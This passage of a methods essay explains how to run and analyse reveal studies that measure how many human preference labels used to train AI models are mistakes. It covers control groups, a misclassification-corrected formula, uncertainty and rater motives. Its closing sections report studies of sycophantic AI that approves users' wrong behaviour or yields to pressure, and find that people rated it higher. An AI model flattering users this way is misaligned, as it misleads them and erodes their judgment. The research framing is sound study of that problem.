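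A baseline also matters when suggestions are wrong, because people make some errors without seeing a suggestion. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw a wrong AI label made the wrong decision 66% of the time, and online participants did so 76% of the time. A control group that saw no suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions, but it still made some, so the AI did not cause all the errors in the other groups.

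Following a wrong suggestion can still be reasonable. In the student experiment, the AI was right in 73% of cases and the participants' first choices in 65.5%, so participants who trusted the AI over themselves would usually have gained. Raters also have good reason to trust a researcher who presents a fact with a source, so those who switch after a true reveal may not be merely obedient. But a high reversal rate is no evidence that the answer key was right, because these experiments show that people would often have switched after a false reveal too.

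### The control groups

A full design has five comparison groups. Raters in three of them have conflicted labels, like those who get the reveal, and differ only in the message they see. The switching rates in this table are invented.

| Group | Message about the snake-plant pair | Switch to B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked again | None | 15% |
| Irrelevant fact | "Snake plants are native to West Africa." | 17% |
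| Sham reveal | "The plant's Latin name is *Dracaena trifasciata*. Response A misspells it. Response B does not give it." | 22% |
| Reveal | "Snake plants need to dry out between waterings. Response A recommends watering every day. Response B recommends letting the soil dry out first." | 60% |

Raters who are asked again see only the reminder and both responses before they choose. The 15% who switch are either wavering or have noticed a mistake on a second reading. The introduction these raters see should not promise additional information, or they will look for it and wonder what they have missed.

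The irrelevant fact adds the experience of receiving a message from the researcher. It should be true, sourced and about as long as the reveal. A separate group should confirm that it favours neither response, since raters can find relevance where none was intended. Someone told that a plant comes from West Africa might reason that the region is hot, so the plant must need a lot of water. In this example, receiving a message adds only 2 points.

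The sham reveal adds what looks like a correction. It names an error in the response the rater chose and contrasts that response with the other one, but the error is too trivial to justify switching. The extra 5 points therefore measure how often raters defer to a correction just because it is one, much as the nonsensical rules did in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. Response A must contain the misspelling in all the groups to keep the comparison fair.

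The remaining 38 points, from 22% to 60%, come from showing raters the fact about watering. The next section uses such rates to estimate how many labels were mistakes.

A false correction, such as telling raters who chose B that snake plants need water every day, is unsuitable as the sham. A rater who cares about accuracy and believes the message should switch to A, just as they would after a true reveal. Subtracting the share who switch would therefore remove sincere corrections along with deference. False corrections are still useful for finding out whether raters check the source and how much harm an error in the answer key would do.

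A fourth group consists of raters who chose correctly at first and are then shown the truth. They have even less reason to switch than raters who saw the sham, so those who do switch have probably misread the message or clicked carelessly. In the student experiment, participants switched only 0.68% of the time when the AI agreed with them. But agreement also makes people stop reading. In one case where the AI confirmed everyone's first choice, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation, and 87% of participants missed it. A low switching rate in this group therefore doesn't show that raters read their messages carefully. Researchers also can't assign raters to this group at random, because membership depends on their first choice.

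The fifth group are new raters who see the truth before they choose. They have no earlier choice to defend, so they help show how many people kept their first choice only because it was theirs. This attachment can be strong. In data from Berger and colleagues, people who had got a case wrong accepted correct AI advice only 34% of the time, whereas a second person who judged the case independently, without seeing the advice, agreed with the AI 71% of the time.

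Researchers should compare fresh raters with everyone in the reveal group, including raters whose first choice was right. In the invented study of 1,000 labels, raters kept 120 conflicted labels after the reveal and another 35 raters switched to the wrong response, so 15.5% of the final labels favored the response that the truth counts against. If only 8% of fresh raters choose that response, attachment to the first choice may account for the other 7.5 points, or about 75 labels. This is probably an overestimate, because fresh raters, who read about watering first, may judge the responses on little else.

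Few studies can run every group. With 75 conflicted labels in each, the margin of error on the difference between 60% and 22% is about 14 points, which is small enough to show that the truth had an effect. Distinguishing the sham's 22% from the irrelevant fact's 17% would take about 1,000 labels in each group. If a study can have only one control, it should be the sham reveal, because its rate already includes wavering and the effect of getting a message.

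### Assigning raters to groups

The researcher should randomly assign each rater to only one type of message, after the rater has made all their first choices, so that the assignment cannot influence those choices. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) also put each participant in only one condition, because people who see several can work out what the researcher is comparing. For example, a rater who sees a trivial correction followed by a serious one may realise that the first was a test.

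Raters differ in how readily they change their minds, so a group with a few stubborn people can have a low reversal rate by chance. Having many raters judge a few pairs each reduces this risk more than having a few raters judge many. The researcher should analyze all raters in the groups they were assigned to, even if they ignored the message. The researcher should also report how many people dropped out of each group, since raters who dislike being corrected may be more likely to leave after being shown the truth.

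All the groups need the same delay, reminder, answer options and questions about their reasons. Wu followed this principle in a separate experiment with AI judges. Wu falsely told some judges that they had preferred the other response, and gave a control group the same sentence with the response they had actually preferred. Any difference between the groups' answers therefore came from the false information, not from the follow-up question.

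### Telling raters afterwards

A rater who has read a false message should learn the truth before leaving. Wu's participants read a full explanation of the swaps and their purpose before they received their payment confirmation code. They could withdraw their data, though none did, and Wu paid them either way. A study with false corrections should do the same and also state the correct fact, since someone who learns only that "some messages were inaccurate" may still act on a false one, for example by watering a snake plant every day. Researchers should never use false corrections about drug doses or other matters where a remembered error could hurt someone.

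Raters in the control groups that received no false message should also see the truth after their last choice, because some of them will have read bad advice twice without anyone telling them what was wrong with it.

Researchers need to keep the labels that these raters produce later separate from ordinary ones. A rater who has learned that a friendly response can hide a serious error may start checking facts or distrusting friendly responses in general. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people's manipulated choices influenced their later ones. Beck and colleagues found no such lasting effect when the first three labels annotators saw were all wrong, but nobody had told the annotators about the errors.

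The researcher should record for every label whether the rater had already seen a reveal or been debriefed, and should recruit new raters for any further study of first choices. Second choices made after a false correction should not go into the training data. Debriefed raters may label more accurately than before, and a developer can check this by giving the same new comparisons to them and to raters from the same pool who never took part.

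## Calculating the share of labels that are mistakes

The simplest way to count mistakes is to count changed choices. Breig and Feldman (2019), in *Pre-Analysis Plan for Risky Mistakes and Revisions*, call a decision a mistake if the person would revise it when later offered the chance, so the share of mistakes equals the reversal rate. A researcher can calculate a better estimate if they know how often raters reverse choices that weren't mistakes and how often they keep mistaken ones.

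### The formula

Let m be the share of conflicted labels that are mistakes, so that 1 − m is the share that are not. Raters reverse a share s of the mistakes (the correction rate) and a share f of the other choices (the false-switch rate). The reversal rate combines the two:

R = ms + (1 − m)f.

Rearranging gives R − f = m(s − f), and therefore

m = (R − f) / (s − f).

The numerator is the observed reversal rate minus the rate you would see if none of the labels were mistakes. The denominator is the chance of a reversal when a label is a mistake minus the chance when it is not.

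Epidemiologists have long used the same adjustment. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and worked out how to adjust it. Here, a mistake corresponds to having the disease, and a reversal corresponds to testing positive. The correction rate is the test's sensitivity, the probability that someone with the disease tests positive. The false-switch rate is the false-positive rate, which is one minus the specificity.

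*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to HIV tests among pregnant women in East Africa. Of the 225 women who took a rapid test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, a rapid test common in the region had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate of the infection rate is 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because the false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 people.

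The validation study could check the rapid test against a more reliable laboratory test. No such check exists for mistakes in ordinary preference labels, so reveal studies have to take s from a different task.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher collects 2,000 labels on comparisons with a checkable fact, then randomly assigns half of the raters to the reveal and half to the sham reveal. Each half has produced 1,000 labels, of which 300 are conflicted.

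- In the reveal group, raters reverse 180 of the 300 conflicted labels, so R = 0.60.
- In the sham group, raters reverse 45 of 300, so f = 0.15. (With the 22% from the earlier table of control groups, m would be 0.60 instead of the 0.64 found below.)
- For the calibration set, the researcher tells other raters that only correctness counts, collects 100 wrong choices and reveals the truth. Raters reverse 85 of them, so s = 0.85.

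The researcher can treat the calibration choices as known mistakes because those raters were trying only to find the correct response. The estimate is

m = (0.60 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 0.64.

About 193 of the 300 conflicted labels were therefore mistakes, or 19% of all 1,000 labels. The 180 reversals would consist of 164 corrected mistakes and 16 false switches. Raters would have left the other 29 mistakes uncorrected.

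The reversal rate is slightly too low here because the 29 uncorrected mistakes outnumber the 16 false switches. It can also be too high. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the formula to correct the scores that AI judges give to other models. They show that the raw rate is too high when the true share is small and too low when it is large. The two are equal when the true share is f / (f + 1 − s), which is 50% in this example.

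The result depends heavily on the correction rate:

| Correction rate (s) | Share of conflicted labels that are mistakes (m) | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.53 | 16% |
| 0.85 | 0.64 | 19% |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 25% |

A researcher who can't measure s well can assume a range for it and report the resulting range for the share of mistaken labels. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, used this approach on early COVID-19 data, assuming only that the tests' sensitivity was between 0.70 and 0.95. Such bounds hold even if the sensitivity varies between settings, as long as it stays within the assumed range. In the invented study, a researcher who assumes only that raters correct at least 70% of their mistakes could conclude that 16% to 25% of the labels were mistakes.

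The formula also applies to Nielsen and Rehbeck's 47%, which is an uncorrected reversal rate. People changed their choices to fit a nonsensical rule in 20% of cases. If we use that figure for f and assume people correct every real mistake, the share of mistakes falls to 34%. With the same f, it would reach their higher figure of 78% only if people corrected 55% of their mistakes. These estimates are rough because people who adopted nonsensical rules may have been less careful than the others.

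### The standard error

All three rates come from samples, so each adds uncertainty to m. When the samples are independent, the standard error in the example is

√[ R(1 − R)/300 + (1 − m)² f(1 − f)/300 + m² s(1 − s)/100 ] / (s − f) ≈ 0.053.

Each term under the square root is the uncertainty in one rate, weighted by how much that rate affects the answer. The false-switch rate applies only to choices that were not mistakes, so its uncertainty matters little when most choices are mistakes. The correction rate applies only to mistakes, so its uncertainty matters more as m grows. Dividing by s − f magnifies all three uncertainties.

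| Source of uncertainty | Conflicted labels | Share of the variance of m |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate (R) | 300 | 58% |
| False-switch rate (f) | 300 | 4% |
| Correction rate (s) | 100 | 38% |

The estimate is 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.75. As a share of all labels, this is about 16% to 23%, allowing for chance variation in the number of conflicted labels. Treating s and f as exact would give a standard error of 0.040 and an interval that is too narrow. The interval covers only sampling error. If the true correction rate is 0.70, for example, the best estimate is 0.82, which is outside the interval.

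This simple interval, which goes back to Rogan and Gladen, assumes that errors in m follow a bell curve. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, it is known to perform poorly because of this assumption. Lee and colleagues use an improved version that adds a few imaginary reversals and non-reversals to each sample before the calculation and cuts off any part of the interval below 0 or above 1. In the example, the improved interval is 0.55 to 0.76, almost the same as the simple one, but the adjustment matters more in small samples.

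In the table, the sham group has three times as many labels as the calibration set but contributes about a tenth as much uncertainty. Assigning 143 of the 400 labels to the sham group and 257 to the calibration set would lower the standard error to 0.048. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, with about ten cases of each kind, to find the best split before collecting the rest.

Even a large budget helps little if s and f are close together. In the student experiment on AI advice, people switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. If a reveal produced the same gap, s − f would be 0.14, and an error of one percentage point in the reversal rate would move m by about seven points, compared with 1.4 points in the invented example. If s equals f, raters reverse mistakes no more often than other choices, and the reversal rate contains no information about m.

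Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem with AI judges that marked answers to biology questions. For answers from one model, the equivalent of s − f was as low as 0.09, and the interval for that model's corrected accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 1.

### What the sham group measures

The formula requires the rate at which raters reverse choices that were not mistakes. The sham group's reversal rate is not exactly this, because that group's conflicted labels, like the reveal group's, include both mistakes and value-based choices.

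Some raters in the sham group will spot the real error when they reread the responses. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that human annotators revised their answers less often than AI models did, but that a much larger share of their revisions were improvements. If many of the 45 reversals in the sham group were corrected mistakes, the true f is below 0.15 and the formula underestimates m. With a true f of 0.05, m would be 0.69.

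Raters who choose at random have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. Suppose that 160 of 300 conflicted labels are mistakes, 80 are value-based and 60 come from people clicking at random, who switch half the time whatever they read. After the reveal, raters reverse 85% of the mistakes and 5% of the value-based choices, for a total of 170 reversals including the random ones. After the sham, they reverse 5% of both, for a total of 42 including the random ones. R is then 0.57 and f appears to be 0.14, so the formula gives 180 mistakes instead of 160. The sham rate understates how often raters reverse choices that were not mistakes, because it also counts the many mistaken labels, which raters rarely reverse after the sham.

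A second calibration group can remove both errors. Let F be the reversal rate in the sham group, and let g be the rate at which raters reverse known mistakes after a sham reveal. If choices that were not mistakes switch equally often in both groups, they cancel out when you subtract one group from the other, which leaves

m = (R − F) / (s − g).

In the example with random clickers, this gives (0.567 − 0.14) / (0.85 − 0.05), or 0.53, which matches the true share of 160 out of 300. The original formula is the special case in which g equals F. To measure g, the researcher shows a sham reveal to some of the calibration raters. The resulting estimate is less precise. In the main example, with another 100 known mistakes and g = 0.15, m would still be 0.64, but its standard error would rise from 0.053 to 0.068.

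Even this version fails if choices that were not mistakes switch more often after a true reveal than after a sham. A true reveal is about something important, so it may press raters harder to give way. It also gives people who had no preference a reason to form one. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish such people from those with a weak preference, who might choose A over B in 75% of contexts and whose labels still carry some information. Someone with no preference who accepts the fact and switches looks the same as someone correcting a mistake. The new label may well be better, but the old one did not come from overlooking something the rater cared about.

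### Whether the correction rate carries over

The calibration set contains only mistakes, while perhaps two-thirds of the conflicted labels in the main study are mistakes. Lee and colleagues show that the formula remains valid despite such a difference, as long as the error rates are the same in both sets. Here, that means raters must correct mistakes equally often in both settings, which they may not do.

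Raters who know that only correctness counts have nothing else to weigh when they read the reveal, so they will probably correct more of their mistakes than people making ordinary comparisons, who may skim the message or feel attached to a response they liked. The calibration set would then overstate s, and the estimate of m would be too low. The estimate could instead be too high if the facts behind the calibration questions are harder to explain than "snake plants need to dry out", because raters may then fail to correct errors that they would have corrected in the main study.

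*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about borrowing evidence from tasks with a correct answer. In the study, 999 people chose between lotteries, and also between options that looked like lotteries but in which every ticket paid the same, so that one option was worth more. People's errors on the riskless tasks closely resembled their cautious choices on the risky ones, which seemed to suggest that the caution was an error too. But when the experimenters made the absence of risk more obvious, the pattern largely disappeared from the riskless tasks and remained in the lotteries. Many participants had apparently mistaken the riskless options for gambles. The study examined how errors arise rather than how people correct them, but s calls for the same care, because two tasks that look alike can still lead people to think in different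 ways.

The calibration should therefore match the main study as closely as possible, with the same kinds of flaw, the same format and the same reminder of the first choice. In a pilot by Breig and Feldman, 33 people chose lotteries by moving a slider, and reminding them of their earlier choice lowered the probability of a revision by 24 percentage points.

The rates must also use the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem in checks on AI agents that handle customers' transactions. Its measure of sensitivity counted recurring patterns of failure, but the formula needed the rate for individual turns in a conversation. A reveal study would make the same error if it used the share of raters who corrected at least one mistake. If raters have an independent 47% chance of correcting each mistake, about 85% of those with three mistakes will correct at least one. Using 0.85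 instead of 0.47 in the formula would make m far too small.

Other statistical methods avoid borrowed error rates. Fiedler favours one in which researchers establish the truth for a sample of the items under study and use it to adjust the estimate for the rest. It performed better than Rogan and Gladen's formula in his tests. But in a reveal study, researchers would need to establish whether each sampled choice was a mistake, which nobody can observe.

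### Impossible results

The formula can give a share below 0 or above 1. With the other rates unchanged, a reversal rate of 0.10 gives m = −0.07, and a rate of 0.90 gives m = 1.07. If s = 0.85, raters should reverse only 85% of conflicted labels even if every one is a mistake, so a rate of 90% could arise only by chance.

Chance is a plausible explanation in that case, since the standard error is 0.06 and the confidence interval extends well below 1. Chance is especially likely when one of the error rates is based on very few observations. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the formula to correct the results of an AI judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, human reviewers had labelled only three items as missing, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

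When the whole confidence interval lies outside the possible range, the error rates used in the correction are probably wrong. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) corrected the measured accuracy of AI judges, and 30 of the 35 corrected values were above 100%. For 28 of those, the entire interval was too. The paper attributes this to the method overcompensating rather than to sampling noise. In a reveal study, such a result would suggest that raters corrected mistakes more readily in the main study than in the calibration. More calibration data of the same kind would narrow the interval but not fix the error.

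A result of zero can be just as misleading. In one batch of conversations in *Catching One in Five*, human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects, but the AI judge flagged nothing, so the corrected number was zero or less. Similarly, if a reveal is so badly written that nobody understands it, nobody will switch, and the formula will indicate no mistakes. The calibration rate doesn't apply here, because it came from messages that people could follow.

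Researchers often replace impossible values with 0 or 1. They should also report the original value, because a reader who sees only "100% of conflicted labels were mistakes" can't tell that the inputs contradict each other. Impossible values can also narrow the range of assumptions. Edwards and colleagues recommend leaving out any combination of error rates that could not have produced the observed data. With R = 0.60 and f = 0.15, for instance, this rules out values of s below 0.60.

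### Several labels from one rater

The standard error above assumes 300 independent pieces of evidence. Ten conflicted labels from each of 30 raters provide fewer, because a stubborn rater will keep most of their labels and an obliging one will reverse most of theirs.

A common way to approximate the equivalent number of independent labels is to divide the number of labels by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of labels per rater and ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same rater. With k = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so 300 labels are equivalent to about 107 independent ones. If the same divisor applies to all three groups, the standard error of m rises from 0.053 to 0.089, and the confidence interval widens to between 0.47 and 0.82.

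Ignoring such groups can make noise look like a finding. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) ran several AI code reviewers three times each on eight test cases with planted defects. One reviewer found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. Treating the runs as independent gave a p-value of 0.017 for the difference, below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. But repeated runs on the same case usually gave the same result, with all three agreeing in 21 of 32 combinations of case and reviewer. When Kwon treated the eight cases as the unit, the p-value rose to 0.0625. More runs on the same cases would not have solved the problem, and Kwon estimates that 12 to 25 cases would be needed. The same reasoning supports the earlier advice to have many raters judge a few pairs each.

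The bootstrap accounts for correlation between labels without a formula for it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar comments. An AI classifier had judged 65,704 pairs of comments from only 82 papers. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement, keeping all the pairs from each paper together. They also drew new values for the classifier's error rates and used them to recalculate the corrected share of similar pairs. The middle 95% of the results formed the confidence interval.

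A reveal study can do the same with raters instead of papers. Each round draws raters, along with all their labels, separately for the reveal, sham and calibration groups, then recalculates m. If many raters judge the same few comparisons, the analysis should also account for that, because one unusually persuasive reveal could affect dozens of labels.

Raters may also make similar judgments because they work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that fatigue or distress could shift a whole workforce's judgments in one direction. This is still a hypothesis. If it is right, resampling raters from a single company would miss this source of uncertainty, and only raters from elsewhere could reveal it.

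### What the average hides

An m of 0.64 can describe very different sets of labels. Suppose that half of the 300 conflicted labels involve serious flaws and half involve minor ones, and that s and f are the same for both:

| Flaw | Conflicted labels | Reversal rate | Share that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 150 | 80% | 0.93 |
| Minor | 150 | 40% | 0.36 |
| All | 300 | 60% | 0.64 |

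Here nearly everyone who chose a seriously flawed response had missed the flaw, while most people who chose a response with a minor flaw did not mind it. Topics and raters can differ in the same way. The average would also be 0.64 if about two-thirds of raters overlooked every flaw and the rest knowingly accepted them all. Only a study with several reveals per rater can detect such a split, so it is worth collecting a few repeated labels even though they help less in estimating the average.

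The error rates may also differ between groups, which makes comparing groups risky. Suppose that 64% of conflicted labels are mistakes among both experts and novices, but that novices understand the reveal less well and correct only 60% of their mistakes instead of 85%, so their reversal rate is 44%. A researcher who uses s = 0.85 for everyone will estimate that only 41% of the novices' conflicted labels were mistakes, and may conclude that novices care less about accuracy.

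Fiedler shows how far such comparisons can go wrong. On the biology questions, one model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another. When the formula used error rates measured on the less accurate model's answers, it put the more accurate model 33 points behind, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. The raw scores also ranked the two models in the wrong order, but the correction more than doubled the error. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful.

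When error rates differ between groups, Edwards and colleagues recommend calculating the corrected share separately for each group, using that group's own rates. This takes a lot of data. If the invented study in the table above were split in half, along with its calibration set, the estimate for each half would have a standard error of 0.07 to 0.08. A researcher who wants to compare groups should therefore choose a few important ones in advance and collect calibration data for each.

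### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate that 19% of labels were mistakes covers only conflicts with the facts the researcher revealed. The other 700 labels agreed with those facts, but some raters probably picked the correct response for a bad reason, such as its length or a false belief about plants. Bernheim and colleagues measured how common this can be on their riskless tasks by asking participants to fill in a table showing what each option would pay. 23% of the tables contained an error. Participants who made an error still chose the better option 65% of the time, so about 15% of all choices were correct despite a misunderstanding. Such choices are not mistakes under the definition used here, but the same reasoning could easily lead a rater to a wrong answer next time.

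Other labels may be mistaken because of flaws in the responses that nobody revealed. A rater who was right to prefer response B's watering advice may have missed that B also recommends a fertiliser that harms the plant. If 5% of the 700 labels are mistakes of this kind, the total number of mistakes rises from 193 to 228, or 23% of all labels. Checking whether raters understood the facts the researcher has in mind can't rule out such mistakes. On the riskless tasks, about a quarter of the objectively wrong choices came from people who had filled in the table correctly.

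The largest gap may be the comparisons left out of the study because they had no checkable truth. Stoye faced the same problem with people who had not taken a COVID-19 test. Without further assumptions, anywhere from none to all of them could have been infected. Suppose only 40% of the comparisons in a dataset have a checkable fact, and 19% of the labels on those comparisons are mistakes. The share of mistakes in the whole dataset could then be anywhere from about 8%, if none of the remaining labels are mistakes, to about 68%, if all of them are.

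Stoye narrowed the range by assuming that people who took a test were at least as likely to be infected as those who did not, which was reasonable when most tests went to people with symptoms. The equivalent assumption, that mistakes are no more common among labels on uncheckable comparisons than among labels on checkable ones, would narrow the range to between 8% and 19%. This seems plausible for poems, where there may be few facts to miss, but much less so for difficult medical or legal questions, which may be uncheckable only because the researcher could not find an expert.

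Raters who leave before the second choice create a similar gap. In the HIV survey, 19 of 244 participants refused the test, and they differed from the others in age, education and other ways. Edwards and colleagues gave more weight to tested participants who resembled those who had refused, which moved the estimate only from 2.4% to 2.5%. A reveal study can reweight its raters in the same way, but this works only if the people who left would have behaved like similar people who stayed. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, caution that an analysis of human ratings has to handle missing answers jointly with the correlation between one person's answers. If a stubborn rater quits halfway through, the data may lose several choices that the rater would have kept, which makes mistakes look more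 common than they were.

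## Interpreting the choices that raters keep

A rater who has seen the truth and still prefers response A may want what A offers, or may still be mistaken. In the invented study, raters kept 120 of the 300 conflicted labels, and the formula implied that about 29 of those were uncorrected mistakes. The formula can't identify which ones, so the researcher has to learn why each rater kept their choice.

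A rater may keep their original choice after the reveal because they care more about something other than accuracy, such as tone or usefulness. Only then is the choice value-based. Other raters may not believe the revealed fact or may not understand why it matters. They haven't yet taken it into account, so nobody knows what they would choose if they did. Still others may accept the fact but keep their choice to defend their earlier decision. That choice is best counted as a mistake, since a label should reflect a comparison of the two responses, not the rater's pride in an earlier answer.

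### Keeping a wrong answer when only accuracy counts

People keep many wrong answers even when they have no competing value to protect. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 Americans to rate factual claims on a slider from "certainly false" to "certainly true". Participants then read an AI's answer to a related question, such as where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, and rated the claim again. The AI's answer was always correct, but participants did not know this. They could earn a bonus for accuracy.

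Average accuracy rose only from 63.3% to 80.0%, so participants were wrong 36.7% of the time at first and 20.0% at the end. If nobody had abandoned a correct answer, they would have kept 20.0/36.7, or 54%, of their wrong answers. Some people did switch from a right answer to a wrong one, so the true share was lower, but still substantial. Hardly any of the wrong answers they kept can reflect their values, because the task was only to say what was true.

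### Not believing the reveal

People switched more often when the AI's answer contained more facts, sources and statistics, and when it stated its conclusion plainly instead of hedging with phrases such as "I'm not sure". Answers that added "undoubtedly" or "I can confidently say" did not produce significantly more switches than hedged answers. A reveal should therefore state the fact plainly, give the evidence, and leave out claims of certainty.

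A rater can reasonably disbelieve the reveal. Suppose a rater is 90% sure that snake plants need daily watering and thinks messages like the reveal are right 80% of the time. The odds in favour of daily watering start at 9 to 1. The reveal divides them by 4, since the rater thinks such messages are four times as likely to be right as wrong. That leaves 9 to 4, or a 69% chance that the rater was right. A rater who trusts the researcher equally but started out only 60% sure would drop to 27% and should switch. The two may therefore choose differently even if both care about accuracy.

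People also disagree about what makes a claim believable. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, far more than any other value. But some people wanted sourced claims, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. A rater in the last group might distrust a reveal because it cites an official body, and it would be a serious mistake to record that rater as someone who doesn't mind falsehood.

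Raters in a reveal study also see two conflicting accounts, because response A is still on the screen recommending daily watering. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, showed people explanations based on the wording of a claim and on its social context, such as who had shared it. People became better at spotting misinformation when the two explanations agreed, but did no better than with no explanation when the two conflicted. Some participants took the conflict as support for what they already believed, while others examined the explanations more critically and looked for further evidence. The reveal should therefore include the reason A's advice is wrong, so that raters don't have to choose between two unsupported claims.

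### Not understanding why it matters

In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, participants also had to say which side the AI had taken, and they were wrong in 9.8% of cases. Someone guessing between two options is right half the time, so as many as a fifth of the answers could have been guesses. Participants who misread the AI usually moved away from its advice. In a reveal study, some of them would look like firm supporters of response A.

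Raters can also miss a message completely. Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, describes a German experiment in which only about 42% of people who read a nutrition text with an AI label reported that it had mentioned a source. The label made little difference to their ratings, but most of them had apparently overlooked it, so the result is weak evidence about how much they cared who wrote the text.

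A rater may also understand the words without understanding the consequences. For example, they could correctly report that A gets the watering wrong but still assume that too much water doesn't harm a plant. The multiple-choice question in the script would not detect this.

### Defending an earlier decision

The more certain participants were at first, the less often they switched. The snake-plant calculation shows that a well-calibrated person would also switch less often when more certain, so this pattern alone doesn't establish stubbornness. Berger and colleagues' data provide better evidence of it, because people who had already judged wrongly were about half as likely to accept the AI's correct answer as a second person was to reach it independently.

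Raters seldom say they are being defensive. They are more likely to offer a respectable reason, and the choice blindness experiment showed that people can give reasons even for choices they never made. Someone who keeps a choice may also be tired, like some of the participants who left conflicts unresolved in the lottery experiments.

### Caring about something else

People reward qualities other than accuracy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of the same small model, GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two told to be supportive or flattering to different degrees. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to prioritize accuracy was right at the end 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most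 flattering one.

The researchers then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, people rated the accurate version 0.78 points less respectful than the ordinary one, 0.64 less satisfying and 0.52 less trustworthy, although it was instructed to be respectful.

Naveed and Fain point out that this doesn't show that anyone knowingly prefers wrong answers. They measured accuracy on one set of questions and approval on another, where no answer was correct. The instructions also changed tone and agreement together, so people may have disliked the version's tone, its disagreement or both.

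### Sycophancy as the hard case

Sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong, is the hardest case to classify because the quality people enjoy is often the flaw itself. A user who has behaved badly and is told "you did nothing wrong" likes the error, whereas a rater in the snake plant example can like A's friendliness and still regret its error.

The main human evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict adapted from a Reddit forum, as the person the forum's readers had voted to be in the wrong. They read an AI response that either approved of their behaviour or sided with the readers. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved.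 The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales when the AI approved.

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People therefore gave better ratings to the AI that made them surer of themselves and less willing to repair the relationship. The first experiment also varied the AI's tone. A warm, human-like style did not significantly change quality ratings or people's belief that they were right, so the approval was mainly what they liked.

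Each participant interacted with only one AI, so they never chose between an approving and a disapproving response. The other AI's responses were outright disapproving, so some of the difference may come from a dislike of criticism. The case that the approving AI worsened people's judgment is stronger for the imagined conflicts, because nobody had established who was in the wrong in the real ones.

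### Whether the liking survives a warning

If people still liked sycophancy after a warning, that might suggest they value it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people, who talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. A banner above the chat carried no warning, a notice that the chatbot was an AI, or a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth version added to that warning that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

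The notice alone had no detectable effect. The warning about agreement lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18, and intention to use it again by 0.15. It did not significantly change people's belief that they were in the right (−0.08) or their willingness to make amends (+0.06).

These last two results do not rule out a small benefit. The confidence intervals extend to 0.19 and 0.17 standard deviations in the helpful direction, past the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had set before the study as the smallest effect worth caring about. Other disclosures may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduces persuasion.

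A warning is also much weaker than a reveal. Users who read "It may agree with you even when you are wrong" can still think that they were right this time. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. After the final ratings, participants learned that the chatbot had taken their side because the experiment required it. If the researchers had then asked for the ratings again, the experiment would have been close to a reveal study.

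### A value or an uncorrected mistake

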